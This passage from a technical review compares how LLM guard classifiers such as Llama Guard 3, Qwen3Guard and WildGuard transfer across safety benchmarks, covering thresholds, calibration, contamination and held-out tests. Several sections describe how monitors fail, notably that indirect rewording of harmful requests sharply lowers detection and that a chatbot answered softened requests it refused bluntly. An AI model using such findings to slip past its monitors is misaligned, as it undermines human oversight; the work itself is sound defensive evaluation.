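The share of harmful items can also change which classifier is best. Hu scores a moderator by its expected cost, (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the share of harmful items and λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. Across Hu's seven benchmarks, the general-purpose model OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%. If misses and false alarms count equally (λ = 1) and half the items are harmful, the expected cost is 0.32 for OLMo and 0.14 for Qwen. If only 5% are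 harmful, it is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen, but a filter that flagged nothing would do better than both, at 0.05. A deployer with mostly harmless traffic therefore has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm before it can usefully rank classifiers.

### Good rankings with poor thresholds

If a classifier still ranks harmful items above harmless ones on a new benchmark but has a low F1, the low score is mostly due to the threshold. Lek and colleagues tested thirteen classifiers on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user queries, and Qwen3Guard 8B had an AUPRC of 89.8, second only to the 4B version. Its F1 at the 0.5 threshold was 68.9, lower than that of five other models. LLaDA-Guard had the best F1, 77.6, despite a lower AUPRC of 84.5. F1 alone therefore understates how well Qwen3Guard ranks harmful queries above harmless ones.

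The smallest ShieldGemma model is a more extreme example. On SafeRLHF, its AUPRC was 90.9 but its F1 was only 26.2. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 50, and flagging every response would give an F1 of 67. The model ranked harmful responses above safe ones well, but hardly any of its scores reached the 0.5 threshold.

Llama Guard 3 shows both kinds of failure, a poorly placed threshold and poor ranking. On BeaverTails it had an F1 of 67.8 with an AUPRC of 89.0, so a lower threshold would probably have raised its F1. On ToxicChat its F1 was 54.0 and its AUPRC only 57.9, more than 30 points below Qwen3Guard's. The rarity of toxic prompts can't explain this gap, because both models were tested on the same prompts, and changing the threshold wouldn't improve Llama Guard 3's ranking of them. Either it fails to recognize much of what ToxicChat's annotators called toxic, or its policy doesn't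 count that material as harmful.

Adjusting the threshold can correct for a classifier policy that is stricter or more lenient overall than the benchmark's, but not for one that covers different topics. If a benchmark counts sexual content as harmful and a classifier's policy doesn't, the classifier will give those items low scores, and both AUPRC and F1 will fall.

Lek and colleagues defend a fixed threshold of 0.5 because tuning it would require knowing what share of traffic is harmful, which deployers often don't know in advance. This fairly describes how people use these models without tuning them. F1 at 0.5 therefore tests the whole product, including the threshold, while AUPRC is a better test of what the classifier has learned.

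### Calibration

A threshold carries over to new data more easily if the classifier's probabilities mean the same thing everywhere. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Evaluators sort the N predictions into M bins by confidence and compute

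ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct and conf is their average confidence. If a classifier gave all its answers with 95% confidence and got 80% right, its ECE would be 15%.

Lek and colleagues averaged ECE over their six mixed benchmarks and PHTest. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest figure, 8.8%, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 9.5% and WildGuard at 10.9%. Qwen3Guard 8B, the best at ranking, had 13.8%, and the smaller Granite Guardian had 25.8%. The averages hide large swings between benchmarks:

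| Classifier | ToxicChat | OpenAI Mod. | XSTest | BeaverTails | XSTest-Resp | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 4.0% | 16.0% | 5.3% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 15.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 8.0% | 20.6% | 3.3% | 12.7% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12.0% | 26.9% | 7.9% | 12.0% | 3.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.7% | 7.1% | 7.7% | 26.6% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

A model's calibration on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its calibration on another. WildGuard, whose training data imitated XSTest's categories, has a calibration error about six times as high on OpenAI Moderation as on XSTest. Llama Guard 3 is the best calibrated of the four models on OpenAI Moderation and the worst on BeaverTails. A deployer who checked any of these models only on XSTest-Resp would trust its probabilities far too much.

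Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't separate bad probabilities from conflicting labels. If a benchmark's annotators labeled as safe some material that a classifier's policy forbids, the classifier will look overconfident even if its probabilities are right under its own policy. ECE also gives no extra weight to the worst mistakes. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same average ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but Llama Guard 4's negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident errors heavily, is more than three times as high.

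Liu and colleagues had studied calibration in nine guard models two years earlier. On WildGuardTest's prompts, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%.

The paper also tested the models on jailbreaks that the HarmBench project had used to validate its classifier. Calibration was generally worse on the jailbreak prompts than on the replies to them, perhaps because a jailbreak changes the prompt more than it changes the reply. On the prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means WildGuard got at most about 13% of the items wrong, and overconfidence alone cannot push ECE above the error rate. So much of the 34.9% must come from correct answers given with low confidence,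 or from the way the paper computed ECE.

On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 19.8% for WildGuard and 14.5% for Llama Guard 3, about twice the figures in the table above. Both papers describe the metric in the same way, so the discrepancy is some reason to suspect the computation. Comparing models within each paper is safer than comparing ECE values between papers.

Scores on jailbreaks also depended on which chatbot wrote the reply. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's replies to 37.3% on Koala's, and the first Llama Guard's F1 ranged from 44.4% on Llama 2's replies to 74.6% on Koala's. Liu and colleagues suggest that guard models trained on one chatbot's replies generalize poorly to others. The share of harmful replies may also matter, because a chatbot that resists most jailbreaks produces few harmful replies, which lowers F1 by the arithmetic above.

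### Correcting the probabilities

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the difference between the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" by a constant T before converting it to a probability. With T above 1, probabilities move towards 0.5 but never cross it. The classifier's decisions at the 0.5 threshold and the order of its scores stay the same, so F1, AUPRC and AUC don't change.

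Hu fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half the items from all seven benchmarks and tested it on the other half. Expected calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. They correct a confidence of 99% to about 85% for the least overconfident model and about 62% for the most overconfident.

But Hu's two halves came from the same mix of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks, which is a harder test. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts went from 14.4% to 14.0%, Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%, and the permissive Aegis-Guard's ECE on ToxicChat worsened from 8.2% to 14.9%. The two experiments used different kinds of model, so they aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that overconfidence is easy to fix with labelled examples from the target data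 and hard to fix without them.

Two other methods need no labels from the target. In contextual calibration, the evaluator gives the model a blank input, records how far it leans towards "safe" or "unsafe", and corrects for that lean. This lowered the defensive Aegis-Guard's ECE on ToxicChat from 20.5% to 9.5% but raised WildGuard's from 19.8% to 39.0%. Batch calibration estimates the lean from the model's average prediction on the target's unlabelled texts. If many of those texts are harmful, the method can wrongly correct for that as if it were bias in the model. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%. Unlike temperature scaling, both methods can also change the model's decisions.

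### One classifier, two scores

Published scores for the same classifier on the same benchmark sometimes differ by more than any transfer effect. Lek and colleagues report a score of 54.0 for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) report 78.9 in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, a paper on detecting harmful prompts from a model's activations. They say they use macro-F1, which raises classifiers' scores when harmful items are rare.

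Macro-F1 can't explain the whole difference. With an F1 of 54.0 on the harmful class, macro-F1 could reach 77.0 only if the F1 on the harmless class were 100. Llama Guard 3 also makes some errors on harmless prompts, so a realistic macro-F1 is about 75.

The scores Mohammad and Bayazıt report are also probably ordinary F1 scores on the harmful class, not macro-F1. SimpleSafetyTests contains no harmless prompts, so a classifier that missed even one prompt would have an F1 of zero on the harmless class and a macro-F1 below 50, but the four guard models they tested scored between 89.7 and 98.5.

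The likeliest explanation is a mix-up of names. The main results list the guard models only as Guard A to Guard D, and an appendix identifies Guard D as Llama Guard 3 and Guard A as a version of NVIDIA's Aegis model. But Guard A's scores are the ones that look like Llama Guard 3's. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on six of the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3, Qwen team | Guard A | Guard D |
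|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 53.8 | 52.9 | 78.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.5 | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Aegis | 71.5 | 70.2 | 88.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| HarmBench | 99.0 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 76.4 | 74.8 | 86.8 |

Guard A scores within about two points of Llama Guard 3 on every row. *GuardReasoner* (2025), which introduces a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, also reports 53.1 for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat. An Aegis model should score much higher than Guard A's 52.9, because *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) measured 75.6 for the defensive Aegis-Guard, and the Qwen team measured the same for NemoGuard, which NVIDIA trained on Aegis 2.0. The evidence therefore favours a ToxicChat score of about 54 for Llama Guard 3, and comparisons that rely on Guard D's name are unreliable.

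Two papers report very different F1 scores for ShieldGemma 27B. Lek and colleagues found 30.2 on ToxicChat and 28.5 on BeaverTails, whereas the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives 72.9 and 67.6. The papers roughly agree about the 9B version, so the difference seems to come from how one team ran the larger model. Lek and colleagues rank the 27B version near the bottom, but that may not be evidence of how well it transfers.

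### Strict and loose modes in Qwen3Guard

Benchmarks disagree about what counts as harmful, so scores may not be comparable even when the metric is the same and the model is correctly identified. The Qwen team designed Qwen3Guard to address this problem. It labels content as safe, unsafe, or controversial, using controversial when harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy. Users can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

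To find controversial examples, the team split its training data into two halves. On each half it trained two models, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, and used both to label the other half. It labeled an item controversial when the two models disagreed. The method relies on the team's earlier finding that doubling the proportion of safe training examples made a model reclassify some borderline items from unsafe to safe. A guard model's strictness thus depends partly on the mix of safe and unsafe examples in its training data, which may be unrelated to the policy of the benchmark used to test it.

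The table gives F1 on prompts, from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, for both modes of the 8B model and for two guard models with a single mode. PolyGuard-Qwen is a multilingual guard model unrelated to the Poly-Guard benchmark.

| Prompt benchmark | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | WildGuard | PolyGuard-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 74.1 |
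| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 89.4 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 80.7 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 87.0 |

Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode, with the same weights, raises its score by 13.9 points on ToxicChat and 12.5 on OpenAI Moderation but lowers it by 15.4 on Aegis. WildGuard and PolyGuard-Qwen score close to Qwen3Guard's strict mode on ToxicChat and Aegis. This suggests that they too are stricter than ToxicChat's annotators, and that much of their apparent weakness on ToxicChat comes from a different definition of what counts as harmful.

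This also explains Qwen3Guard's low F1 in the comparison by Lek and colleagues, who ran it in strict mode because they judged that its best setting. Their ToxicChat score of 68.9 matches the Qwen team's strict-mode score. If they had used loose mode for only ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and had matched the Qwen team's scores there, Qwen3Guard 8B would have averaged 87.2 instead of 82.8 and come first by more than two points.

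Training with three labels changes the model as well as its threshold. In an ablation on the 4B version, the Qwen team trained a model with only two labels, which scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. The three-label model scored 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode and 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode. In either mode alone, it beat the two-label model on one benchmark and did worse on the other.

There is no obvious rule for which mode suits which kind of text. On the Arabic portion of RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the 8B model scored 88.4 in strict mode and 43.5 in loose mode. In another multilingual comparison, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reported a higher average in loose mode (87.1) than in strict mode (78.9).

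Switching between strict and loose mode changes scores much less for responses than for prompts. Over seven response benchmarks, Qwen3Guard 8B averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode. The Qwen team suggests that prompt benchmarks differ from one another because some label borderline prompts safe, on the assumption that the chatbot will reply safely, while others label them unsafe so that they are blocked before the chatbot replies. Annotators have less to disagree about when labelling a response, because it shows what the chatbot did.

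### Audits of the labels

*GuardReasoner* reports scores on six prompt benchmarks before and after wrong labels were corrected. Llama Guard 3's score rose from 53.1 to 54.7 on ToxicChat and from 76.2 to 78.6 on WildGuardTest, and fell from 79.7 to 77.7 on OpenAI Moderation. These changes are far smaller than those from switching Qwen3Guard's modes. Labelling errors of this kind can't account for Llama Guard 3's poor result on ToxicChat.

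*CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a system for applying new safety policies without retraining, includes an audit that overturned some of ToxicChat's labels. The paper attributes the disagreements more to a mismatch of aims and the messiness of real chats than to careless annotators. ToxicChat labels toxicity and jailbreaking separately, and an evaluator who merges the two labels must decide how to count a jailbreak attempt that the chatbot refused, since the prompt was hostile but the exchange did no harm. Sexual content is also disputed, because policies differ on whether explicit text that gives no instructions counts as a violation.

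To separate policy differences from labelling errors, Hu had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items from six benchmarks under the released policy, without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with those labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.89 and 0.87. This suggests that labels are fairly reproducible once the judge knows which policy to apply. The sample has only 25 items per benchmark and doesn't include ToxicChat, but the result fits other evidence that conflicts between benchmarks come more from their policies than from random mistakes.

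The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* adds to the unexplained disagreement over SafeRLHF scores. It reports 45.2 for Llama Guard 3, while Lek and colleagues measured 88.6. Different thresholds are unlikely to be the cause, because the two papers' scores for Llama Guard 3 agree closely on other benchmarks.

### Whether choosing a mode still counts as transfer

The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 on prompts for the 8B Qwen3Guard, three points above PolyGuard-Qwen, using whichever mode (strict or loose) scored higher on each benchmark. With one mode fixed throughout, the average is 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen's 87.0. The lead on prompts therefore comes entirely from choosing modes after seeing the results. On responses, choosing the better mode for each benchmark adds only 0.3 points to the strict average, and Qwen3Guard leads WildGuard by 3.7 points in strict mode and 2.5 in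 loose mode.

The 90.0 is a useful estimate of what a deployer could achieve after finding out which mode suits their data. It is not strictly a transfer score, because the choice of mode depended on the test labels. Choosing between two modes on each of seven benchmarks raised the score by nearly four points. A freely chosen threshold gives an evaluator even more room to fit the test labels, especially on a benchmark as small as Aegis, which has 359 prompts.

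The same choice would be legitimate if the evaluator based it on the benchmark's written policy before running the model. An evaluator who read that a dataset tolerates borderline prompts could pick loose mode without looking at the labels, much as Inan and colleagues put OpenAI's category descriptions into Llama Guard's instruction. The benchmark would then test whether the model can follow a stated policy, which is what a deployer with their own rules needs to know.

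Deployers can also set a threshold from harmless traffic alone, by choosing a score that only a small share of it exceeds. Some tests of classifiers that reason before answering do something similar and report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Deployers must be confident that the sample is harmless, but they do not need harmful examples, which are rarer and harder to label. This method also fixes the false-positive rate across benchmarks, so differences in recall cannot come from one classifier being stricter than another.

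## Tests on newly written prompts and specialist material

Outsiders often can't tell whether a guard model's developers used a public benchmark, so some researchers have tested guard models on prompts that were unpublished when the models came out. Scores on these prompts are often much lower, though there is little evidence that the models' memorizing public benchmarks is the main reason.

### Public prompts against new ones

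In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Published collections supplied 1,300 of them: JailbreakBench (mostly direct requests), two sets of jailbreaks, and ordinary conversations from the OpenAssistant project. The other 145 were new. Most avoid openly harmful words and place the request in a plausible setting, such as a work task or a research project.

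The table covers nine of the models. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which a model gave the expected verdict. Young doesn't report how many harmful prompts each model flagged in each set, but the last two columns can be calculated from the paper's totals. The figures for new prompts are ranges because they depend on how many of the few harmless new prompts each model judged harmless.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Change (points) | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
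|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 | 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | −9.9 | 59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | −26.2 | 22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | −27.8 | 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 | 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | −38.6 | 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | −40.6 | 49% | 19–26% |
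| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 | 84% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 | 90% | 29–36% |

Young interprets Qwen3Guard's drop as a sign of severe overfitting to public benchmarks, and possibly of contamination (test items or near copies of them in the training data).

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set. Harmless prompts make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts (38%) but only 10 of the 145 new ones (7%), by the paper's totals. A filter that flagged nothing would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 32 points with no change in its behaviour. Llama Guard 3 8B was close to such a filter in this test. It passed 97% of harmless prompts and caught about a fifth of harmful ones in both sets, so the different mix of prompts accounts for nearly all of its 26-point drop.

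The mix explains little of Qwen3Guard's result, because its recall on harmful prompts alone fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%. WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 lost roughly half of their recall. Sampling error can't explain losses this large either. With 145 prompts, the 95% interval around 33.8% runs from about 26% to 42%, so it is unclear whether Qwen3Guard or WildGuard did better on the new prompts. The true uncertainty is larger, because 75 of the prompts share just two kinds of framing.

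Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 5B as the model that generalizes best, but its 6.5-point drop is within the margin of error and is weak evidence of quality. The model caught only half of the harmful public prompts and passed only 66% of the harmless prompts overall, so its score had less room to fall. It caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard but raised many more false alarms.

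### Whether the new prompts are harder

The new prompts are almost certainly harder. Young acknowledges that the team wrote them in styles it expected to succeed. Overall, the models missed 8–24% of harmful prompts in JailbreakBench's categories, about 45% in the two public jailbreak collections, and 74–88% in the five new categories that Young lists. Users had shared many of the public jailbreaks by 2023, so these should have been among the easiest prompts if memorization explained most of the high scores, yet the models missed nearly half of them.

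Some of the labels are also debatable. Young's published examples of new prompts include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a plea for a late refund. When a guard model passes a prompt in those two categories, the error figures usually count it as a missed harmful prompt. Young's annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), but a refund request may still be harmless under the policy that a guard model applies, so some of the counted misses may be correct verdicts.

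### Telling contamination, overfitting and difficulty apart

Contamination, overfitting and difficulty would all lower scores on new prompts, but each would produce different results in further tests. If contamination inflated the public scores, a model should do better on test items that appear in its training data than on similar items that don't. If a model has overfitted to the style of public benchmarks, it should do well on new prompts in that style and badly on equally harmful requests in another, and training on the other style should close the gap. If the new prompts are inherently ambiguous, extra training should help much less, and careful human readers should struggle too. Young's comparison changes familiarity, style and difficulty together, and Young concedes it can't prove contamination.

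Searching the training data for benchmark prompts is the most direct test of contamination. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) did this in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* for their own guard model, a 0.6-billion-parameter model for Russian and English. Of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts, 21.3% overlapped with its training data. Removing the 199 exact copies changed F1 from 82.29 to 82.30, so the copies had not inflated the score. Removing every prompt that shared at least half of its word sequences with a training text lowered F1 to 80.9. On the other benchmarks they rescored, removing overlapping items changed scores by at most about two points.

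This evidence comes from one small model, and the search can't detect translations or loose paraphrases. Removing copies also doesn't undo what the model learned from related examples. Outsiders could run the same check on WildGuard but not on Qwen3Guard.

Oblakov and colleagues also set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development and scored the finished model on them once. It caught 91% of the prompts, all of which were attacks, but it also flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% of the harmless replies in the two sets used to guide development. The replies continued role-play scenes that jailbreaks had started, and this unusual style probably caused many of the false alarms. Young's new set has only ten harmless prompts, so it could hardly have revealed a failure like this.

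*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) aims to separate the effect of new wording from the effect of harder wording. It uses 647 harmful requests from Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, another public set of harmful requests. Each request appears in three versions that ask for the same thing indirectly, directly or bluntly. One version is the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two other models and two human annotators checked that the intent hadn't changed. Karne set each guard model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts, then kept it fixed.

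| Guard model | Indirect versions flagged | Direct versions flagged | Blunt versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard 7B | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 59% | 74% | 76% |

At least half of the direct and blunt prompts were new text, yet most of the guard models flagged nearly all of them. Unfamiliar wording alone therefore had little effect on detection, while indirect wording reduced it a lot. Qwen3Guard's fall from 99% to 40% is about as large as its fall in Young's test, even though every request here came from a public dataset. Indirect wording could therefore explain most of Young's result without any contamination.

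Karne used Gemma 4, a chatbot, to test whether indirect requests are simply milder. Gemma 4 refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful as a reply to the original request.

The guard models could still partly recognize the indirect versions. WildGuard's AUC on them was 0.96 and Qwen3Guard's was 0.85, so many of the missed requests had raised scores that still fell short of a strict threshold. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of other requests and tested it on the held-out requests that Gemma answered. Recall rose from 24% to 98%, compared with 42% after training on the same data without the rewrites. False alarms also rose. A version that also trained on harmless requests at all three levels reached 89% recall. Since training closed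 most of the gap, much of the original weakness seems to come from the model using blunt wording as a shortcut for detecting harm.

### Prompts from live traffic

Prompts from recent production traffic lack the artificial feel of prompts written by researchers. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) built six test sets, mostly from traffic that passed between April and June 2026 through a commercial guard model run by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Three sets contain familiar harms in unfamiliar disguises: classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation. The other three contain kinds of harm that Sangfor's model had not been trained on: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

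The table averages F1 within each group. All four guard models came out before the traffic was collected.

| Guard model | Six public benchmarks | Three new disguises | Three new kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.6 | 85.8 | 46.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.4 | 84.6 | 61.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.2 | 60.0 | 32.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.2 | 39.8 | 24.2 |
| *Flagging everything* | – | *70.6* | *71.9* |

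Qwen3Guard did as well on the new disguises as on public benchmarks, which suggests that its public scores are not mostly memorized. All four models did much worse on the new kinds of harm, where each averaged a lower score than a filter that flags everything. This is partly because policies differ on what counts as harmful. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma scored below 1 on the territorial claims, which few policies outside China would count as harmful. But dangerous safety advice is harmful by almost any standard, and Qwen3Guard scored only 55.4 on it, compared with 88.8 for YuFeng-XGuard.

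These sets are hard because Ming and colleagues filled them with harmful prompts that Sangfor's model had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged. Other guard models probably make some of the same errors. Much of the text is Chinese, which Ming and colleagues think put Llama Guard and ShieldGemma at a disadvantage.

After training on synthetic data for each threat, Sangfor's model scored at least 96 on all six sets, up from between 22 and 84. Its average on the public benchmarks rose only from 85.3 to 86.8. A model's public average can therefore stay almost constant while its ability to catch other kinds of harm changes greatly.

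### Finance, medicine and law

Specialist fields pose a related problem, because a harmful request may contain no words that would alarm a general reader. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and someone who asks how to hide one may be asking for help with fraud. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built ExpGuardTest, a test set of 2,275 prompts and prompt-response pairs of this kind.

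Choi and colleagues collected technical terms from Wikipedia, filtered them with GPT-4o and had three people vote on the rest, which left 2,646 terms. GPT-4o then wrote harmful prompts around each term, and they derived harmless prompts from Wikipedia articles. Other models wrote the responses. Three language models from different developers labelled every item, and Choi and colleagues kept an item only if at least two of the models agreed on its category of harm or agreed that it was harmless. This removes ambiguous items, so the set may be easier than real specialist traffic.

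Choi and colleagues describe the test set as expert-annotated, but experts checked only the 964 finance items. These experts were co-authors with banking experience. Their labels agreed closely with the models' labels (kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses), but they were revising existing labels, which tends to raise agreement. Nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the other 1,311 items.

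The table compares each classifier's F1 on ExpGuardTest with its averages on public benchmarks, six for prompts and five for responses. Three of the benchmarks appear in both averages, so there are eight in all.

| Classifier | Specialist prompts | Public prompts | Specialist responses | Public responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard 7B | 93.3 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 78.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.4 | 84.2 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
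| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 82.9 | 75.5 | 87.2 | 65.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.3 | 67.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 84.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama Guard | 59.3 | 69.7 | 46.5 | 57.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 17.3 | 68.4 | 9.3 | 58.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5 | 36.7 | 0.6 | 33.4 |

Some existing guard models held up on specialist prompts. WildGuard scored about the same as on public prompts, and Aegis-Guard scored higher. Small differences between the columns mean little because the share of harmful items varies by benchmark, but neither model's score collapsed as in Young's test. Only ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service scored very low. Their policies are narrow, whereas ExpGuardTest also counts fraud and unqualified professional advice as harmful. WildGuard's lowest score was 62.8, on medical responses, which could reflect either its own errors or errors in the unchecked labels.

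Results in education are also mixed. In *EGS*, Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested two guard models on 1,000 private items about risks to school pupils. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 65.1, close to its average of 66.7 on four general benchmarks, while Qwen3Guard scored 73.6, below its average of 83.1. Fei and colleagues apply a stricter standard than general guard models do because the users are adolescents, so some of Qwen3Guard's drop may be due to the difference in policy.

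ExpGuard scores 93.3 on specialist prompts, but this does not measure transfer, because about a third of its 56,653 training examples came from the same process as the test set. Its results on public benchmarks are better evidence. Aegis 2.0 supplied some of ExpGuard's training prompts and WildGuardTest favours WildGuard, so the fairer comparison is on the other four public prompt benchmarks, where ExpGuard averages 86.0 and WildGuard 84.0.

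The specialist data contributed little to that lead. When Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without it, the average on public prompts fell only from 85.7 to 85.1. Leaving out the general human-written prompts lowered it to 81.3. On specialist prompts, the model without specialist data scored 85.3, eight points below the full model and about level with WildGuard. On specialist responses it still scored 92.0, so the specialist examples account for very little of ExpGuard's 15-point lead over WildGuard there.

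## Experiments that hold out one dataset at a time

Anyone who tests a released guard model has to guess what its developers trained it on. Researchers who train their own classifiers can avoid this by leaving one whole dataset out of training, testing on it, and repeating the process for each of the others. This design is called leave-one-dataset-out (LODO). Most of the evidence from it concerns probes, because a probe takes minutes to train, while a guard model would need a full training run for every dataset.

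### How the method works

The researcher starts with K datasets, D_1 to D_K, whose items all carry a label such as malicious or harmless, and then follows four steps:

1. Set aside one dataset, D_i.
2. Train a classifier on all the other datasets together.
3. Score the classifier on D_i.
4. Start again with a new classifier, until every dataset has had its turn.

The score for dataset D_i is

LODO_i = M(f_(−i), D_i),

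where f_(−i) is the classifier trained without D_i, and M is accuracy, AUC or some other metric. The overall result is either an average of the K scores or a single score computed from all the held-out predictions pooled together.

The usual alternative is cross-validation, in which the researcher shuffles all the items, divides them into, for example, five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset then has items in both the training and test data. Suppose the harmless items include emails from the energy company Enron and the malicious ones include AdvBench, a set of one-line harmful requests. A classifier could learn that anything resembling an Enron email is harmless and anything resembling AdvBench is malicious. It would score perfectly on both without having learned what makes a request malicious. A random split can't expose this rule because the rule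 also works on the test items. If the Enron emails are left out of training, the classifier has to judge them some other way.

Random splits overstate accuracy even more when prompts are built from templates. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a detector with 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% on a test in which three types of attack were held out of training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test items shared their first 50 characters with a training item.

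Holding out a fixed group of datasets is better than a random split, but the result depends on which datasets the researcher picks. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) trained detectors on 18 datasets and tested them on nine others, which contained 10,327 harmless prompts but only 376 malicious ones. Holding out each dataset in turn gives a separate score for each, which matters because the scores vary so much.

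### Fomin's results on four base models

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the method to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password from a chatbot, as well as harmful requests and jailbreaks. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 to hold out.

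The classifier was a linear probe, a logistic regression on the base model's activations at the end of the user's message. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the datasets' own test splits, but 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. The chance that a random malicious prompt scores below a random harmless one rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8% under LODO.

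| Base model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

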